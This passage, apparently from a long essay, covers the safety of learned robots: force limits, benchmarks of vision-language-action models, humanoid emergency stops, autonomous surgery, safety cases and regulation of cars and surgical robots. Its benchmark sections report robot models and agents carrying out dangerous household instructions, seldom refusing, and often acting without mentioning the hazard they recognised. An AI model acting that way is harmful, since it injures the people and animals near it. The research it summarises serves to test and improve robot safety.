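The limits on force don't take into account what the robot is doing. A robot that tips a cup of boiling tea onto someone's lap at 0.1 m/s may satisfy all of them. They partly cover a knife, because the permitted speed falls in proportion to the area of contact. The usual speed limits assume an area of up to one square centimetre. If the edge touches only one square millimetre, the limit for a hand drops from 2.2 m/s to about 0.02 m/s. But the underlying thresholds are for blunt pressure, and a blade can cut by sliding sideways with hardly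 any pressure.

The 2025 edition of the standard has a much longer clause on grippers and tools than the old edition, and an annex on the hazards they bring. This works in a factory, where someone decides months beforehand that the robot will hold a screwdriver and can then put a guard on it. But a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model picks up whatever the user mentions, and nobody can assess every object in a kitchen in advance. The standard doesn't require such an assessment, because it excludes consumer products, service robots for the public, medical uses and personal healthcare.

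### Testing models that follow instructions

So the model itself has to distinguish handing a baby a knife from handing a baby a spoon. Tests from 2026 suggest that current models mostly don't act on that difference unless developers train them to.

*HazardArena* (2026) has the clearest figures, because the researchers used a physical arm. They trained π0, a vision-language-action model, on five kinds of task. Each had two safe instructions and a dangerous one that required much the same movements, and the arm attempted each instruction 100 times. After training on safe examples only, it completed 46.0 percent of the safe tasks and 39.6 percent of the dangerous ones, so the skill it learned from the safe tasks had carried over to the dangerous ones.

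The researchers then added examples of refusing. Dangerous completions fell to 0.4 percent, or two in 500 runs, while safe completions stayed about the same at 47.4 percent. This is encouraging for a remedy that takes little effort, but it covers only five families of hazard, which the researchers chose. A low rate of completed harm also doesn't prove that the arm refused, because in the longer tasks it sometimes began the dangerous procedure and then dropped something.

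Robots that fail at their tasks can look safe in other tests as well. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests eight vision-language-action models and twelve agents in which a vision-language model controls the robot by calling ready-made movements. It uses 91 simulated hazardous household scenes, including one where the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. The vision-language-action models almost never refused, and they did little harm only because they could seldom do the tasks. Further training to make them more capable made them more harmful.

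The agents were better at recognizing dangerous instructions than at refusing them. When asked directly, ten of the twelve judged more than 87 percent of the dangerous instructions to be risky, but only two refused in more than 70 percent of runs when they controlled the robot. Harm was most common when the danger appeared only in the image, and in about half of the harmful runs the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Asking a model about safety is therefore a poor substitute for testing how it controls a robot arm.

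*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested robot models with instructions and scenes that threatened a person directly or through fire, electricity, water or a fall. Ten families of models produced unsafe actions in 100 percent of cases, and the best performer, OpenVLA, did so in 95.67 percent. These figures need careful reading because the only passing answer was to stay still. Any predicted movement above a tiny threshold counted as unsafe, including, it seems, one that would have moved the gripper away from the person's hand. The result shows that these models almost never refuse to act in these situations, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people they would hurt.

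A robot can also cause damage while doing what it was told. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) gives simulated examples in which the robot completed its task but pushed an unrelated object out of place, or pressed on something with a spike of force that ended within one control step. Many simulators score success only by the final positions of objects, so these runs would count as perfect. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), which covers eight vision-language-action models, separates two abilities that a single score would combine: recognizing that an instruction is dangerous, and avoiding obstacles and people while carrying out a task.

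Researchers have proposed many programs, called *verifiers*, that judge a robot's behaviour automatically. Wan and colleagues reviewed about 150 of them and sorted them by who or what does the judging. When a robot carries hot coffee to someone in a chair, for example, a human observer is the best judge of whether it did so safely, but nobody can afford to pay people to watch every run. A written rule, such as "keep the cup upright and 30 centimetres from the face", takes almost no effort to apply, but it needs correct positions for the cup and the face. A trained network can judge from video alone, but it may err in any kitchen unlike those in its training data. The policy's own confidence score is the easiest signal to obtain, but it can be high even when the robot is spilling coffee on the person.

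Across these kinds, Wan and colleagues found that verdicts become less trustworthy as they become easier to obtain, earlier and more frequent. This trade-off is awkward for safety because a verdict that arrives after the spill can improve the next version of the robot but can't help the person in the chair. The same difficulty appears when a second network generates a video of what the robot would do for a verifier to judge. If the generated arm holds on to a cup that the real arm would drop, the verdict is wrong however good the verifier is.

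Force limits and refusal training protect against different accidents, so a household robot needs both. Force limits are based on physics and cover blunt collisions. Refusal training relies on examples, and nobody has yet shown how well it works for hazards those examples don't include.

### Machines that fall when they stop

When someone presses the emergency stop on an ordinary industrial arm, heavy-duty switches cut the power, the brakes close and the arm stays where it is. It needs no software or electricity to remain safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that a walking humanoid has no such state, because it falls without power. Its nearest equivalent is standing still, which requires working sensors, motors and control software to keep it balanced. The paper calls this difference the *fail-passive gap*.

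Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work cell to find out how much of the usual safety equipment still applies. A Unitree G1 humanoid carried small cubes in an area of 3 by 1.5 metres. The one open side was guarded by a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone passing through. When someone broke a beam, a safety computer sent the robot a wireless command to stop and stand.

The equipment outside the robot can meet the strictest ratings for machinery. In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines, the two switches that cut the power are calculated to fail dangerously 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, or about once in 690 million hours. In the humanoid cell, the robot's own balancing software replaces those switches, and nobody has a failure rate for it.

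The researchers tested what happens when the wireless link fails by interrupting it in four different ways, three times each. In all twelve trials, the robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a robot that fell in 22 percent of such stops would still have a 5 percent chance of passing all twelve trials, assuming they were independent.

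In the worst case, the robot also takes about 1.1 seconds to come to a standstill after someone breaks the beam, and up to one second of that is the robot's own stopping time. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers nearly 1.8 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the cell, and the robot may be walking toward them.

Unlike a car, a walking robot isn't always safer when it stops faster. If a stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stand. If it brakes too hard, it may topple, and the protective stop itself causes an accident. A learned monitor can predict whether the robot could still stop safely from its current position and step in before a safe stop becomes impossible, but Ding and colleagues note that this prediction doesn't provide the failure rate that certification requires.

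Most robot standards assume a machine that is bolted down or stable without power, as IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, observed in a report on humanoids. According to BSI, the British standards body, none of three existing standards fully covers balancing robots in factories. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal care robots doesn't apply to industrial sites.

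A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to close this gap. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so it should appear around the middle of 2028. By mid-2026 it had become a committee draft, which national standards bodies review before a public version is released. ISO limits it to workplaces that keep the public out. It doesn't cover homes, medical robots, or the hazards of carrying loads such as molten metal or acid. The trade site Robot Today reports that China is the only country with a complete national standard for humanoids.

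For homes, ISO is revising its twelve-year-old requirements for personal care robots. The draft covers how to identify hazards and assess risks, but it sets no limits and proposes no test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). A company could therefore follow the draft and sell a humanoid that hands out hot drinks without having to show that the robot stays below a particular force.

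### Surgery and its levels of autonomy

Surgeons injure patients on purpose to treat them. Pain-based limits are meaningless under anaesthesia, and a minimum distance between robot and patient would make the operation impossible. In hospitals the main protection is the surgeon who controls the instruments, so the first thing to know about a surgical robot is how much it does by itself. Guang-Zhong Yang and other roboticists proposed a six-level scale for this in the journal *Science Robotics* in 2017.

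| Level | Name | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | follows the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1 | Robot assistance | guides or restricts movements that the surgeon makes |
| 2 | Task autonomy | performs a task, such as a row of stitches, that the surgeon starts |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | proposes plans for a task and carries out the one the surgeon picks |
| 4 | High autonomy | makes medical decisions while a surgeon supervises |
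| 5 | Full autonomy | performs a whole operation without a surgeon |

Hospital robots are near the bottom of the autonomy scale. *Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), a review in *npj Digital Medicine*, examined the 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. On its version of the scale, 86 percent were at level 1, the lowest level, and 6 percent had reached level 3. The FDA recognised only two of the 49 as using machine learning. Nothing in more recent reporting suggests that this has changed much.

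### Why soft tissue is hard to model

The skull-base robot whose boundaries Kouskoulas and colleagues proved safe had an advantage over most surgery because bone keeps its shape. A flat boundary that the surgeon defines before the operation is still in the right place an hour later. A section of bowel moves with every breath and changes shape whenever an instrument pulls on it, so a boundary around it has to change too.

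To prove anything about such tissue, engineers would need equations for how it stretches, and those differ between patients, between organs, and between healthy and inflamed parts of one organ. The tissue's response also depends on how far and how quickly a tool has already stretched it. A cut changes the equations abruptly because the two pieces no longer pull on each other. A camera shows the surface, but whether the tissue is about to tear depends on the tension inside it, and fat may hide an artery. Bleeding may also block the camera's view of the surface.

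A robot that has to touch people can't make up for an uncertain model by keeping a wide margin, which is the usual solution. A car can stay another ten metres from an obstacle, but a surgeon who stayed another centimetre from a tumour would fail to remove it.

Writing down the requirement is just as difficult. To remove a gallbladder, the surgeon has to close and cut the cystic duct, which joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct. Cutting the main duct by mistake is one of the worst errors in this operation, and the two ducts can look alike in an inflamed patient. A rule against cutting any duct would forbid the operation, so the rule has to be "cut only the cystic duct." A program can check that only if something identifies the duct, so the requirement depends on perception, as "detect every pedestrian" did for cars. Some harm doesn't show during the operation, since a row of stitches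 in the bowel may look perfect and leak four days later.

Engineers can make parts of the requirement precise by limiting the force on an instrument, keeping its tip within the camera's view, or forbidding cutting before a clip is in place. Each rule prevents one kind of accident, but a robot could follow any of them and still harm the patient in another way.

### Pigs, gallbladders and rabbits

The best-known early experiments used STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, which sews together the two ends of a severed bowel. In 2016 its developers reported that it had done this in open surgery on live pigs under human supervision. In 2022 a group at Johns Hopkins University reported that STAR had done the same by keyhole surgery, which is harder because the instruments and camera have to work through small openings. STAR operated on four live pigs, which the researchers then observed for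 a week. It generated plans for the stitches, and an operator chose among them. Its stitches were more consistent than those of expert surgeons working by hand or with a remote-controlled robot.

STAR relied mostly on explicit planning. It measured the tissue, calculated where each stitch should go and tracked how the tissue had moved. The operator could therefore inspect a plan and reject it before the needle touched anything. But STAR's developers had built it for one task with a regular geometry.

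SRT-H, which Kim, Chen and colleagues at Johns Hopkins presented in *Science Robotics* in 2025, learned from demonstrations instead. One neural network turns camera images into short English instructions, such as to grab the duct or move the left arm, and a second turns each instruction into movements of the instruments. The task was a central part of gallbladder removal, a 17-step sequence of placing clips on the duct and the artery and then cutting between the clips.

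The researchers tested the robot on eight pig gallbladders that were not used in training. It completed the procedure on all eight without help. The first network detected the robot's mistakes and issued about six corrections per gallbladder. For example, when the gripper missed the artery, the robot tried again.

The robot's ability to correct itself matters more than a flawless first attempt, because developers can't train it never to miss. But it needed about one correction for every three steps, so errors were routine. The gallbladders had been removed from the animals and didn't bleed or move with breathing, so a failed grasp only delayed the procedure. In a living patient, the same slip could tear the artery, and the robot would then have to try again amid the bleeding.

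Eight successes also don't rule out a high failure rate. A robot that failed in 31 percent of cases would still have a 5 percent chance of completing eight in a row. Surgeons wouldn't accept a rate close to that for a routine operation. Showing that the true rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 gallbladders without a failure.

The 2026 appendectomies on live rabbits address some of these objections, since the tissue bled and moved, but a surgeon shared control with the robot. A robot that only assists, like Wang and colleagues' suturing assistant, may be easier to introduce into hospitals, because most of its failures only require the surgeon to grab the thread.

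For all these systems, the closest thing to a safe state is a surgeon taking over. This works only if the surgeon is watching closely, despite automation complacency, and can immediately tell what the robot was doing. Taking over also takes longer than releasing a button, because the surgeon may have to move an instrument that is still holding tissue.

Some moments in an operation are much better than others for handing over to a surgeon. Before the first clip goes on, a robot can release the duct and withdraw with little lost. Once both clips are in place, it can wait for minutes. Halfway through the cut, it probably has to finish. Developers could mark these points in advance, have the robot ask for approval just before each irreversible step, and give it a planned way to finish or back out of the step it is in. This would require a separate safe response for each of SRT-H's 17 steps, and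 developers would have to test each response on tissue that bleeds.

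## Who approves a machine that nobody can prove safe, and on what evidence?

Engineers present their evidence for a machine's safety in a safety case. Who reviews it, and whether they can stop the machine from being used near people, depends on the machine and the country. In the United States, the FDA must authorise a surgical robot before a company can sell it to hospitals, but no federal agency has to approve a driverless car before it carries passengers.

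### A fragment of a safety case

A safety case begins with a claim. For example, a company might claim that on dry streets in daylight, at up to 13 m/s (47 km/h), its car stops for anyone standing in its path. The company then argues that this claim is true if four smaller claims are true, and it needs evidence for each of them.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects the person at least 25 metres away | 3,000 test encounters without a miss | Up to one person in 1,000 could still go undetected, and more among groups missing from the tests |
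| The estimated distance is within 10 percent of the truth | Measurements from the same encounters | Errors may be larger in low sun |
| If both are true, the car brakes in time | A machine-checked proof | The proof assumes braking of at least 6 m/s² |
| The brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² | Tests with worn tyres and hot brakes | Nobody tested loose gravel |

A reviewer can check the argument separately from the evidence. The car needs 13²/12 = 14.1 metres to stop, so detecting someone at 25 metres leaves almost 11 metres to react, which is enough. The first row is the weak point. If the fleet meets 10,000 such people a day, the tests can't rule out that it fails to detect ten of them, however good the proof in the third row is. The company could run more tests, add a second kind of sensor or lower the speed. A good reviewer would also ask how many of the 3,000 people used wheelchairs.

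*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) sorts the available evidence into two kinds. Methods that analyze a component's internal workings, such as formal verification, work better for single parts, while methods that only compare inputs with outputs often work better for the whole system.

Safety cases can fail because the people who write them want to conclude that the machine is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people who compiled the aircraft's safety case had missed the design flaws behind the fire, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe. A company whose autonomous vehicles have driven a hundred million miles safely could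 easily make the same mistake.

### What the standards require

Four standards describe what developers of driverless cars should put in a safety case. They cover different causes of accidents, so a company normally needs more than one.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how bad the injury would be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still keep control. In a driverless car, the rating for control is almost always the worst, since nobody can take over. For hazards in the strictest class, the standard allows random hardware faults to cause a dangerous failure at most about once in 100 million hours. But a car could meet every hardware target in ISO 26262 and still misjudge a pedestrian. The Uber car in Tempe misjudged a woman with a bicycle, and it logged no sensor or system failure.

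ISO 21448 covers accidents like that one, in which everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Developers search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, fix the ones they find, and then argue that few unknown ones remain. That argument is the hardest step, and it usually rests on statistics.

ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification from 2024, applies both ideas to learned components. It requires engineers to specify and check the training data as they would a mechanical part. UL 4600 covers the complete autonomous vehicle. It requires a safety case and lists in detail the topics that the case must address. It also requires an independent assessment and continued monitoring after release, so that a claim can be rejected if evidence from the road contradicts it. UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a driving test, so a company could follow it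 carefully and still choose a safety target that the public would reject.

Older software rules require engineers to trace each line of code to a requirement and run tests until every line and branch has been used. This works well for a line that triggers full braking when an obstacle is closer than 21 metres. But a neural network's code consists of a few short routines that multiply, add and set negative numbers to zero, and they run in much the same way for every image. A test with a single photograph of an empty road can therefore achieve almost perfect coverage without showing whether the network detects pedestrians.

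The network's behaviour comes from its weights instead, and nobody can identify which weights implement the requirement "detect people in wheelchairs". Engineers can trace that requirement to data, for example by showing how many wheelchair users appear in the training and test images. This is useful evidence that the developers tried to teach the network to detect wheelchair users, but only testing can show how well it learned to do so.

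### Carmakers that certify their own cars

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA does not approve models before they go on sale, but it can test cars afterwards, investigate suspected defects and order recalls. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not whether a program can drive.

Tesla's Cybercab has exposed a difficulty in this arrangement. The car has no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of them into commercial service in Austin and told NHTSA that they complied with all applicable standards. The agency opened a query the same day, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. It wants to see the process and technical data behind the certification, and to know how far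 Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

The word "applicable" matters because regulators wrote many of the standards for cars with drivers. The braking standard, for example, has long required a foot control. A company that builds a car without one can either persuade NHTSA to grant an exemption first or conclude that the rule can't apply to a car with no driver. NHTSA has not listed the standards in question, and opening a query does not mean it has found that Tesla did anything wrong. Even a flawless certification would not be evidence that the car notices a child between two parked vans. Federal officials mostly learn whether it does from crash reports, after the car is in traffic.

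### California's permits

California also requires its own approval. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use, and a second agency licenses passenger services. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the San Francisco accident. It can also restrict part of a service, as when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

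Revised rules that the DMV proposed in 2025 call for a safety case and, for ordinary cars, at least 50,000 test miles in each phase. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the true rate is probably below

3/50,000 = 60 per million miles,

about 40 times the human rate that IIHS found. So the mileage can expose a crude fault but can't show that a car is as safe as a person. Its main value is that officials get to see a car's behaviour in stages, with a chance to stop it between them.

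### Surgical robots

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, as Agler (2026) explains in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*. Most moderate-risk devices need only be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If no such device exists, a company can ask the FDA to create a new category with its own controls. For high-risk devices, the company must demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly. Agler, an FDA official, warns that adding autonomy to a moderate-risk device can move it into the strictest procedure.

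Some learned functions have already passed the easier route. In Moon Surgical's Maestro system, a learned component recognises the surgeon's instruments and moves the camera to keep a chosen one in view. If it aims the camera badly, the surgeon sees the mistake at once and it is only a nuisance. A machine that cuts in the wrong place could injure the patient before anyone can intervene, and the first risk on Agler's list is that a machine may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it.

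The FDA published draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices on 24 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). The 50-page document (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026) sets out what the FDA wants to see about a robot's stability and delays, control of the instruments' motion, cybersecurity, clinical data and the training of surgeons. Finishing the guidance quickly is one of the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

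Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a post from a company that insures device makers, explains that the draft covers robots under a practitioner's direct control or supervision, with the console in the same operating room. The draft does not cover autonomous robots, though some of its recommendations may still be relevant to them. It seems unclear to me whether it would cover a robot like the one that shared control with a surgeon while removing rabbits' appendixes. Another American health agency, ARPA-H, is offering up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous robots, including some that would treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

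Device makers consider even the narrower draft too detailed. In a letter of 23 November, their trade association AdvaMed asked the FDA to make it more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to the headline of Struck (2026), *Advanced Medical Technology Association Urges FDA to Make Robotically Assisted Surgical Device*. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want narrower cybersecurity requirements, consistency with the agency's other guidance, and answers about animal testing and simulation. The questions about animal testing and simulation deserve the most attention. Simulated tissue would spare animals and allow thousands of trials, but a learned controller most needs to handle tearing and bleeding, which are hard to simulate.

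The FDA discussed autonomy in medical robots at a workshop on 2 and 3 December. It had by then authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) describes the workshop's purpose as improving the agency's understanding of such robots so that it can weigh their benefits and risks. The agenda included terminology, key technical considerations and future policy. The agency is still working out what to call these functions, so it is not close to saying how many successful operations it would want to see.

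The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI, published in August, is more specific about what the agency can't yet evaluate. Reviewers normally test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative devices, the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). Many people had expected draft guidance at this point, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), but the agency published questions instead. The discussion paper isn't specifically about surgical robots, but a robot that takes spoken instructions from a surgeon and acts on what its camera shows would pose the same testing problem.

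One of those questions is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty at approval in exchange for strong monitoring and control of changes afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists some forms the monitoring could take, such as repeating benchmark tests or having clinicians review samples of the output. The exchange seems fair for software that drafts a report, because a doctor can correct the draft, but it is a poor one for a robot that cuts tissue, because monitoring would detect a mistake only after the robot had made it on a patient.

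### Europe's two sets of rules

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, makers of ordinary robot arms can usually assess their own products. The new regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". This rule could cover a network that stops an arm when someone approaches, but would not cover one that only decides how to pick up a cup, provided that something else protects the person. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason, besides the mathematical ones, to keep machine learning out of the safety layer.

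The phrase "self-evolving" is ambiguous. Most robot networks have fixed weights once they leave the factory, so a manufacturer might argue they don't evolve. I think that reading would defeat much of the rule's purpose, because a fixed network is just as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning.

The AI Act adds requirements for learned safety components in products that need outside assessment. Their makers have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. These requirements were due to apply in August 2027, but lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. They also wanted to handle the AI requirements for machinery through the Machinery Regulation, so that machine makers wouldn't have to meet two overlapping sets of rules.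 So for about a year and a half, outside assessors may have to judge learned safety functions in machines before the detailed requirements for them apply.

For cars, by contrast, a national authority has to approve each type of vehicle before sale, and an EU regulation from 2022 sets out how to do this for fully automated driving. The authority examines the manufacturer's safety management and documents, and has the car tested. Most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply to cars directly, but the EU is supposed to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

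### Software that changes after approval

An approval covers a machine as it was on the day it was approved, but a company may retrain the network the following month. Each regime differs in which changes it allows freely and which it restricts.

| Rules | Changes the company can make alone | Changes that need approval |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules for cars | Any driving software | None, but the company must report the repair of a safety defect as a recall |
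| California's permits | Improvements within the permitted domain | A wider domain, such as new kinds of road |
| FDA, medical devices | Minor changes, and those that follow an authorised plan | Changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| EU approval of car types | Updates that leave the approved features unaffected | Updates that affect them |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Changes that the manufacturer foresaw and assessed | Unplanned changes that create a new hazard or increase a risk |

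The FDA can authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, in which a company describes beforehand what it may change in a device, how it will test the result and what the result must achieve. For a network that recognises surgical instruments, the plan might allow retraining on images from new hospitals if the network still recognises at least 95 percent of instruments overall and 90 percent at every hospital. The company could release a version that meets both thresholds without another application, but it would have to apply again to release one that recognises 97 percent overall and only 85 percent at one hospital.

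SAGES, a society of surgeons, points out that regulators designed the device classes for products with fixed functions, and a plan of this kind adapts them fairly well. The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning. But the plan depends on its test, which gets weaker if the company keeps reusing the same images. And if the plan covers only recognising instruments, the company would need a new application to add the ability to cut.

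Under the federal rules for cars, Waymo could send its school-bus correction to the whole fleet without waiting for approval. That speed is useful when a correction works, but NHTSA is still asking whether this one did.

Machines can also become less accurate without any update when hospitals buy new cameras or treat different patients. The AHA, which represents American hospitals, told the FDA that existing rules don't fully account for this drift and asked for risk-based standards for checking devices in use. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that device makers want the agency to rely on the quality systems they already have to run. Those systems may be adequate if they require the company to measure accuracy at each hospital, because relying on complaints will miss a network that slowly gets worse.

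### Whether approval should come first

One argument for independent approval is that pedestrians can't refuse the risk or inspect a car's safety case, and the company that wrote it loses money if approval is denied. Safety cases can also miss hazards that nobody meant to hide, as happened when the people who compiled the one for the Nimrod aircraft overlooked a fire hazard. An outside reader who gains nothing from approval is more likely to ask about wheelchair users. A review before release could also catch a fault before it reaches the whole fleet.

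Opponents can point out that independence is hard to achieve. American law requires federal approval of new airliners, but Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. In 24x7's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation*, the medtech association AdvaMed also argues against having outside laboratories test AI devices. It warns of duplicated work and higher costs, and doubts that the laboratories would understand each device well enough. AdvaMed's members have a financial interest because they would pay for the laboratories, but the concern about expertise is reasonable.

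The other objection is delay, but for updates we can estimate when a review prevents more injuries than the delay allows. Suppose a share q of updates are harmful and reviewers catch a share c of those. If a harmful update would injure H people before the company withdrew it, each review prevents q × c × H injuries on average. If a good update prevents g injuries a week and the review takes w weeks, the delay allows an average of (1 − q) × g × w injuries that the update would have prevented. With the invented values q = 2 percent, c = 50 percent, H = 100 and g = 0.5, a review prevents one injury on average and each week of delay allows 0.49, so the review reduces injuries overall if it takes less than about two weeks.

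| Length of review | Injuries prevented per review | Injuries caused by delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| 1 week | 1.0 | 0.5 |

On these figures, a twelve-week review of every update does more harm than good, but a one-week review is worthwhile. The result depends heavily on c, which nobody knows for learned software. If reviewers can't tell a bad network from a good one, even a short review only adds delay.

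I find the case for prior approval weak for routine retraining but convincing for a machine's first release without a human in control, a car's move to freeways, or a surgical robot's move from stitching to cutting. In those cases there is less of a record to go on, H may be much larger, and a delay of a few weeks matters less. A change that only makes the machine more cautious, such as keeping cars away from a school in the mornings, should normally need no prior approval, although the company should report it the same day.
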